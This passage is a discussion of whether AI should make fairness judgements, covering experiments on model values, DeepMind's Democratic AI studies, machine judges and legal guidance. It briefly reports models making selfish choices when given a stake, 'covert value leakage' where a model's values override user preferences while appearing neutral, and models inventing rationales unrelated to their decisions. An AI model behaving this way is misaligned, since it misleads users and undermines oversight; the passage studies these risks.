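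Often we cannot tell from the answers which explanation is right. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), a paper on the moral consistency of models, includes among its test prompts a passage on how to share money among public libraries. The passage recommends a basic level of service everywhere, with the surplus going to busy branches and underserved neighbourhoods. An egalitarian, a utilitarian and a follower of Rawls could each find something to like in this. They would disagree only if the surplus could not pay for both, and the passage does not settle that case.

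Neuman proposes tests in which the explanations predict different choices. Some use invented peoples called the Orins, Belans and Taves, so that the model cannot rely on associations with real groups. Suppose two policies would give them these levels of well-being:

| | Orins (70% of people) | Belans (20%) | Taves (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Policy 2 | 48 | 45 | 40 |

If the model has an equal chance of being any person, the expected well-being is 53 under the first policy and 46.6 under the second. If it has an equal chance of belonging to any *group*, the figures are 40 and 44.3. A model that follows Harsanyi will therefore choose the first policy in the first case and the second policy in the other, while one that gives priority to the worst off will choose the second policy in both cases. If the choice changes when the experimenter gives the Taves the name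 of a real group, the model is responding to the name. The experimenter can also make a historically dominant group the poorest and see whether the model now protects it.

Comparing the model before and after its later training would test the fourth explanation. If concern for the worst off appears only afterwards, it probably came from the developer's raters or principles. The second and third explanations are harder to separate because both concern pretraining. One test would be to ask a model the questions about luck and merit that Almås and colleagues put to people in 60 countries. A model that had averaged humanity's views should answer close to the worldwide result, whereas one that repeated the views of Western institutions should reject inequality caused by luck more firmly. Neuman cites a 2023 study by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, which found that models' opinions were closer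 to those of some demographic groups than others. This finding counts against the idea that models simply average everyone's views.

According to its abstract, Neuman's second draft compares people, base models and fully trained models, but it reports no results. Existing experiments are only suggestive. When Han and colleagues replaced the pirates with siblings, competitors and refugees, the models' approval of a share did not systematically rise or fall, with few exceptions. This is consistent with the first explanation, but also with the models having learned a fixed rule about envy from textbooks.

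Neuman also warns that a model may be impartial only because it has nothing to gain, and that this could change if it becomes an agent with lasting goals and a role in an organisation. The pirate experiment gives some support to this worry. The models had no use for treasure, but when the question gave them a share, several made selfish swaps significantly more often than people did.

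## Which parts of a fairness judgement to assign to a machine

It helps if an arbitrator has nothing to gain, but this does not settle which parts of the work a program should do. Dividing the flood fund takes at least seven steps, and they can go wrong in different ways.

| Step | Example from the fund | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Establish the facts | Whether Ben lost 8,000 | A belief that goes against the evidence |
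| Predict the effects | Whether Cleo could stay in her home with 2,000 | A forecast that goes against the evidence |
| Choose the criterion | Loss, equality or need | Disputed |
| Apply the criterion | Whether Ben's emergency savings reduce his need | Payments that don't serve the aim, or a disputed reading of it |
| Check consistency | Whether the payments change if Ana and Cleo swap names | Verdicts that contradict each other |
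| Give reasons | Telling Ana why she gets nothing | Reasons that had no effect on the decision |
| Hear objections | Ana replies that she owes her savings to a bank | A mistake that nobody corrects |

Instrumentalists and their opponents agree that people can use reason to test facts, forecasts and consistency, so there is a good case for assigning those steps to a program that is more accurate than people. They disagree about choosing the criterion. If reason requires justice, choosing well is a skill, and a machine might have more or less of it than a person. If instrumentalists are right, no machine's criterion could be more rational than a person's, so better reasoning would not justify letting the machine choose. Kelsen would add that a machine could work out which division is just on the assumption that need ranks above equality, but could not establish that the assumption is true.

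Even fact-finding involves some values, which is why the jurors could agree on the probability of guilt and still reach different verdicts. If Ben has lost his receipts and his claim is 40 per cent likely to be genuine, whether to pay him depends on how much worse it would be to refuse him wrongly than to pay him wrongly, and a program cannot find that out from the evidence.

### People set the aim and the machine finds the means

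The simplest division of labour is for people to choose the values and a machine to work out how to achieve them. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) tested a version of this at the AI laboratory DeepMind by training a program to design a rule for sharing money that people would vote for.

Four people played an investment game online. In each round one player received 10 coins and the others received an equal number each, between 2 and 10. They could keep their coins or put some into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent before a rule shared it out. Suppose the richest player contributes 5 of her 10 coins, while the others have 4 each and contribute everything. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2, and three familiar criteria would divide it like this:

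| Criterion | What it counts | Richest player | Each other player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Nothing but being a player | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of one's own coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to play and vote as earlier participants had. The program tried out rules on these simulated players, because learning by trial and error on live ones would have been too slow and expensive. New participants then played ten rounds under the program's rule and ten under a rival rule, and voted on which to use for the last few paid rounds.

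The program's rule won 66 per cent of the votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 61 per cent against the libertarian one and 55 per cent against the liberal egalitarian one. It was also broadly liberal egalitarian, but paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. Where inequality was greatest, it won only 47 per cent against the liberal egalitarian rule, which was not reliably different from a tie. In another comparison, 61 former players trained for about an hour, then shared out the money themselves and earned £2 for each vote, but 63 per cent of new players preferred the program's rule.

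Another version of the program was trained on simulated players who cared only about their own return. Its rule paid mainly the three poorer players, who formed a majority. When real people played under it, the richest player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, so 57 per cent of participants preferred the original program's rule. Finding the means therefore took knowledge of how people behave, which is the kind of knowledge the machine is meant to supply under this division of labour.

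Even with a vote, Koster and colleagues had to choose a final value, and they chose majority approval. They say that the vote relieves researchers of choosing an objective for each subject, but they acknowledge that a majority can neglect a minority. In the flood fund, if the claimants voted for whatever paid them most, an instruction to find the most popular division would have no stable answer.

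| Division | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Who would outvote it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 8,000 | 4,000 | Ana and Cleo, who prefer B |
| B | 4,000 | 0 | 8,000 | Ana and Ben, who prefer C |
| C | 5,000 | 7,000 | 0 | Ben and Cleo, who prefer A |

Whatever the division, two claimants can gain by taking money from the third. The investment game avoided this partly because participants compared only two rules, and partly because a player who got nothing back would stop contributing.

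*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) describes a later experiment in which the researchers themselves set the program's aim, which was to maximise the total that four players kept. The players received money from a common pool, and whatever they returned grew by 40 per cent. Equal payments usually made the pool collapse, because people could live off what others returned. Payments in proportion to the last round's returns permanently excluded anyone who returned nothing, and no game under that rule ended with all four still playing. The program excluded such players for a few rounds and then made them a generous offer. Under its policy, 65 per cent of games lasted to the end, and more than half of those ended with all four still playing.

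The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that imitated the program. It mixed equal and proportional payments, giving equality the weight

*w* = (*R* / 200)²²

where *R* is the amount in the pool, which could hold 200. With 150 in the pool the weight is about 0.002, and with 190 it is about 0.32, so payments become nearly equal only when the pool is almost full. A retrained version of the program produced more money than this rule, but the players preferred the rule and judged it fairer and easier to understand. It also left them more equal, so the result does not show whether they valued the clarity or the equality. Either way, they apparently cared about more than the total, which was all that the program had been told to pursue.

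This research is still far from public policy. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews related work on auctions and taxes. But *Social Environment Design* (2024) points out that the 2022 experiment covered only one family of games, and that an earlier program for setting taxes, the AI Economist, pursued a fixed goal that its participants had no vote on. Koster and colleagues reject "AI government" and want elected people to decide whether to adopt what a program designs.

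### When the aim is vague

People who vote between two complete rules don't have to interpret anything, but real instructions are seldom complete. Suppose the donors tell a program to cover the neediest first, and Ben has 3,000 in emergency savings. If the program counts the savings, his uncovered loss is 5,000, and 3,000 remains for Ana after he and Cleo are paid. If it ignores them, Ana gets nothing. The donors never considered whether to count savings, so whoever decides makes a new value judgement while supposedly just applying theirs.

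Legal rules can leave cases unsettled. H. L. A. Hart's example was a rule that forbids vehicles in a park, which clearly covers cars but may not cover roller skates. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, the legal philosopher John Tasioulas notes that the law can also leave open a range of criminal sentences, because its terms are vague or the relevant considerations have no common measure. On this view, people cannot finish choosing the values before the machine starts work.

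A language model might fill the gaps with its own values. *Value Leakage* (2026) uses its title for cases in which a model's values influence an answer against the user's explicit or implied preferences. It calls the leakage covert if a user who believed the model's statements would wrongly think the answer unbiased. The test is to ask a question many times, varying a detail that should not matter, and compare the answers. For example, if the donors said that the source of people's savings was irrelevant, one could describe Ben's as wages in half the trials and as lottery winnings in the rest. If he got less in the lottery trials, the model would probably be applying a view about desert that the donors had excluded. If there was no difference, the model might be following instructions, or it might have no view about lottery winners.

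Defenders of the original division of labour can reply that the machine should send open questions back to people, who may not need to answer them all. Ten open yes-or-no questions leave 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to complete the criterion, and a program can calculate everyone's payment under each of them. If only the question about emergency savings changes anyone's payment by more than 100, the donors could reasonably answer that one and ignore the rest.

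But the program can do this only for questions that someone has noticed. A claimant's house may be undamaged, but the neighbour who used to look after her may have had to move away. A human clerk could also miss why this matters. So vagueness is a good reason to keep someone available who has the authority to settle new questions, but not to bar machines from applying criteria.

### A machine that helps people revise their values

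New cases sometimes lead people to change a criterion instead of completing it, and a program could help with this too. The woman who divided money among the bus passengers tested her principle on a case in which one person's treatment would use up the whole fund. A program could supply many such cases, point out contradictions and describe how each division would affect the people involved. Instrumentalists have no reason to object, since this corrects beliefs and improves coherence. If some final values are irrational, the program might also be able to identify any that she holds. But to check its record on such questions, unlike its record on forecasts, she would have to rely on her own judgement about which answers were right.

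Some evidence suggests that this kind of help works. In a study published in *Science* in 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and their colleagues asked small groups in Britain to write down their opinions on divisive political questions. A language model drafted a statement for each group and revised it in response to the members' criticisms. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups became less divided. These results are encouraging about reaching agreement, but people can also come to agree on a worse view.

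In a less reassuring experiment, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl (2023) asked 767 Americans whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five. Participants first read advice from the chatbot ChatGPT, which had argued for each side on different occasions. Their judgements moved towards whichever advice they read, even when they knew a chatbot had written it. Most said they would have judged the same way without the advice.

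Covert value leakage would be particularly harmful to someone who is revising her values, because she has less to check a program's advice against. Teachers, friends and novels also influence people covertly, but a single model may advise millions and push them all in the same direction. The risk is smaller if the program supplies cases and objections from several sides and leaves the verdict to her, and if she can later defend her conclusion without its help.

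### Why a correct verdict may not be enough

Some critics would object to a machine judge even if all its verdicts were right. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, grants that a machine might write exactly the same words as a good judge. He imagines a Martian who predicts the ink marks on the judge's page from the positions of particles, and a "syntax monster" that predicts them from patterns in other texts. Both conclude that Tom should pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks what the decision was based on, the only true answer is that certain particles or words were arranged in certain ways. That answer explains where the verdict came from but doesn't justify it, whereas "because there is a rule" is at least the right kind of answer, even if the rule is a bad one.

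Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks every system that works by correlation has this defect, no matter how accurate it becomes. The defect does no harm in economic forecasting, because economists rely on correlations anyway. So his argument is compatible with letting a machine predict what 2,000 would do for Cleo, but not with letting it decide that she should get 2,000.

The American legal scholar Eugene Volokh, by contrast, proposes accepting machine judges if their written opinions persuade a panel of experts at least as well as those of human judges. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that the reasons in such an opinion may support the verdict but did not produce it. He adds that many cases have no single right outcome before they are decided, so the outcome is right partly because a defensible process led to it. A human judge could consider each case afresh, but the machine's decision would then be redundant.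 Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts that juries are a difficulty for his argument, since they do not explain their verdicts.

His claim that such a system cannot decide on the basis of a rule is open to doubt. A calculator shows 12 because of its voltages, but also because 7 and 5 make 12. One could test whether a rule similarly affects the output of a program for the flood fund. If changing its instructions from need to proportion changes Ana's payment from 0 to 6,000, while changing the typeface has no effect, the rule evidently helps produce the payments. Ebrahimi Afrouzi would say that the program still only predicts what people would accept as following the rule. He also appeals to a consensus that human reasoning does not reduce to processes in the brain, whereas a program's reduces to its circuits, but philosophers disagree about this more than he suggests.

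One of Tasioulas's objections applies however the program reaches its verdict. A judge can ask whether to commit herself to the law, and then take responsibility for a particular decision. A program can do neither, so it cannot answer to Ana for leaving her with nothing. The people who designed and installed it are responsible for the system in general, but none of them decided her case. He compares two kinds of doctor in Plato's *Laws*. One treats slaves by trial and error and hurries on without explaining, while the other treats free citizens, talks to them and gets their consent.

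Tasioulas leaves open how much this value should count against better or faster decisions. He reports backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. Somebody who has waited ten years for a judge might well settle for a verdict that no person takes responsibility for. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that governments cause such delays by underfunding their courts, which may be true but does not help the person who is waiting.

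The demands for reasons and for an answerable judge don't depend on final values being rational. Tasioulas does connect answerability with an ability to assess ends as well as means, and an instrumentalist would deny that reason can assess ends. But even if the instrumentalist is right and the choice of need over proportion is non-rational, Ana can still ask who made that choice, whether the trustees applied it to Ben as they did to her, and whether they have the right figure for her savings. Now suppose reason proves that need is the correct criterion. If a passer-by works this out, takes the 12,000 and gives it to Ben and Cleo, Ana has a complaint against him because he had no authority to divide the money, even though he divided it correctly.

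### Being able to object

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why people need someone who is obliged to listen to them. From 2015 the government used tax records to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. The benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the records showed income for a whole year, so the scheme often divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year and nothing in the second appeared to have earned 1,000 in every fortnight. The government then demanded that such people repay benefits they had properly received while out of work, and left them to prove what they had earned, sometimes years earlier. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

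The victims were already in the right under the official criterion, so they needed the government to look at their payslips rather than adopt a new theory of justice. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue in "The Right to Contest AI" (2021) that people should therefore have a right to challenge automated decisions as well as a right to information about them.

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, warns of "value laundering", in which officials avoid such challenges by hiding a political choice inside an apparently neutral machine and then blaming the machine for the result. The trustees of the flood fund would be doing this if they decided to count emergency savings and then told Ben that the computer had calculated his payment. American federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact".

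To prevent this, Caputo would require agencies to record how they set a system's weights, tolerable error rates and trade-offs. They would have to treat any update that materially changed the outcomes as a change to the rule itself. He also wants auditors to check whether the officials who are supposed to review a machine's recommendations actually do so. An official who approves 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has an average of 72 seconds for each, and has probably not read the files.

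Caputo is more hopeful about machines than the critics of machine judges. He accepts that a language model can invent a rationale that had nothing to do with its decision, but points out that people also misreport their reasons. Researchers may eventually be able to inspect a model's internal workings in a way they cannot inspect an official's brain. If they succeed, experiments could partly answer Ebrahimi Afrouzi's question about what a verdict was based on.

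### How fair people think machine judges are

In two experiments published in 2022, Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that Americans considered proceedings before a machine judge less fair than the same proceedings before a human judge. The gap shrank when the machine held a hearing and when people could understand its decision. The gap seemed to come mainly from beliefs about how accurate and thorough the judge would be, and less from a feeling that only a human could understand the litigant. If so, better machines might close much of it.

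Other results vary with the task. Theo Araujo and his colleagues found in 2020 that 958 Dutch adults often rated automated decisions as highly as those of human experts, or higher. When Min Kyung Lee and Su Baykal had groups divide things using algorithms that provably meet mathematical criteria of fairness, about a third of the participants thought the result less than fair. Some said the algorithm had ignored other ideas of fairness. In a second experiment, people thought divisions reached by group discussion were fairer than the algorithm's. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami, whom Tasioulas cites, reports that the offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge, even one who would make more mistakes.

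Most of these studies are several years old, and judging an imaginary trial is different from losing a real one. The studies also measure whether people would accept a machine's authority. That acceptance matters if courts want people to obey them, but people have willingly accepted unjust judges before. So even a large majority in favour of machine judges would not answer Ana's complaint if nobody would hear her objection.

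### Who may choose

Even if values are non-rational, it does not follow that machines must never judge. People sometimes argue for such a ban because choosing between need and proportion takes feeling, which machines lack. But people can choose need themselves and let the machine apply it. The claimants could also agree to toss a coin, which has no feelings either. To support a ban, the argument needs a further premise, perhaps that nobody should decide what people get without being able to care about them.

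The people affected by a fairness judgement should decide whether a machine chooses the criterion, even if no criterion is more rational than any other. Some argue that in that case a machine's choice is as good as anyone's, and cheaper, but this does not entitle the machine to choose for them. Similarly, hardly anyone thinks that reason can rank soup above salad, but a waiter may order for the whole table only if the diners ask him to, because it is their dinner.

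It is less obvious who should decide how to divide the flood fund. The donors gave the money, the trustees agreed to distribute it, and the claimants have to live with the result. An instrumentalist will regard any answer as another value that reason cannot establish. She can still hold a view about who should decide, but she cannot derive a position on machine judges from her theory of rationality alone.

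### Courts, arbitrators and the law

Institutions have mostly used machines to prepare decisions that a person then makes. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. It assesses the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews and issues. The press reported in 2019 that Estonia planned a "robot judge" for small claims, but Estonia later denied having any such project.

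Some judges also use language models for parts of their work. In 2025 a British tax judge, Christopher McNall, disclosed that he had used AI to summarise documents, and stressed that the decision was his own. That year two American federal judges withdrew rulings full of errors and later said that their staff had used AI tools. The mistakes were in facts and citations, which people often regard as the safest work to delegate, and nobody had delegated a choice of values.

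Official guidance generally takes the same position. The guidance for judges in England and Wales, revised in October 2025, makes them personally responsible for what they issue and advises against using AI chatbots for legal research. Interim guidance for the American federal courts warns against delegating core judicial functions to AI. China's Supreme People's Court ruled in 2022 that AI may assist judges but not decide in their place, and Colombia's Constitutional Court took a similar view in 2024.

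The European Union's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it helps a court research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a particular case, or if it is used in a similar way in out-of-court dispute resolution. Purely administrative help, such as removing names from judgments, is not high-risk. The preamble says that AI may support judges but that a human must make the final decision. Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to apply to court systems from August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027.

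European data protection law already gives people some rights against automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the assessment had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that the company could tell her how different data would have changed the result. If a program ran the flood fund, a similar explanation might tell Ana that she would have received 3,000 if the trustees had counted Ben's emergency savings, so that she could at least dispute the decision not to count them.
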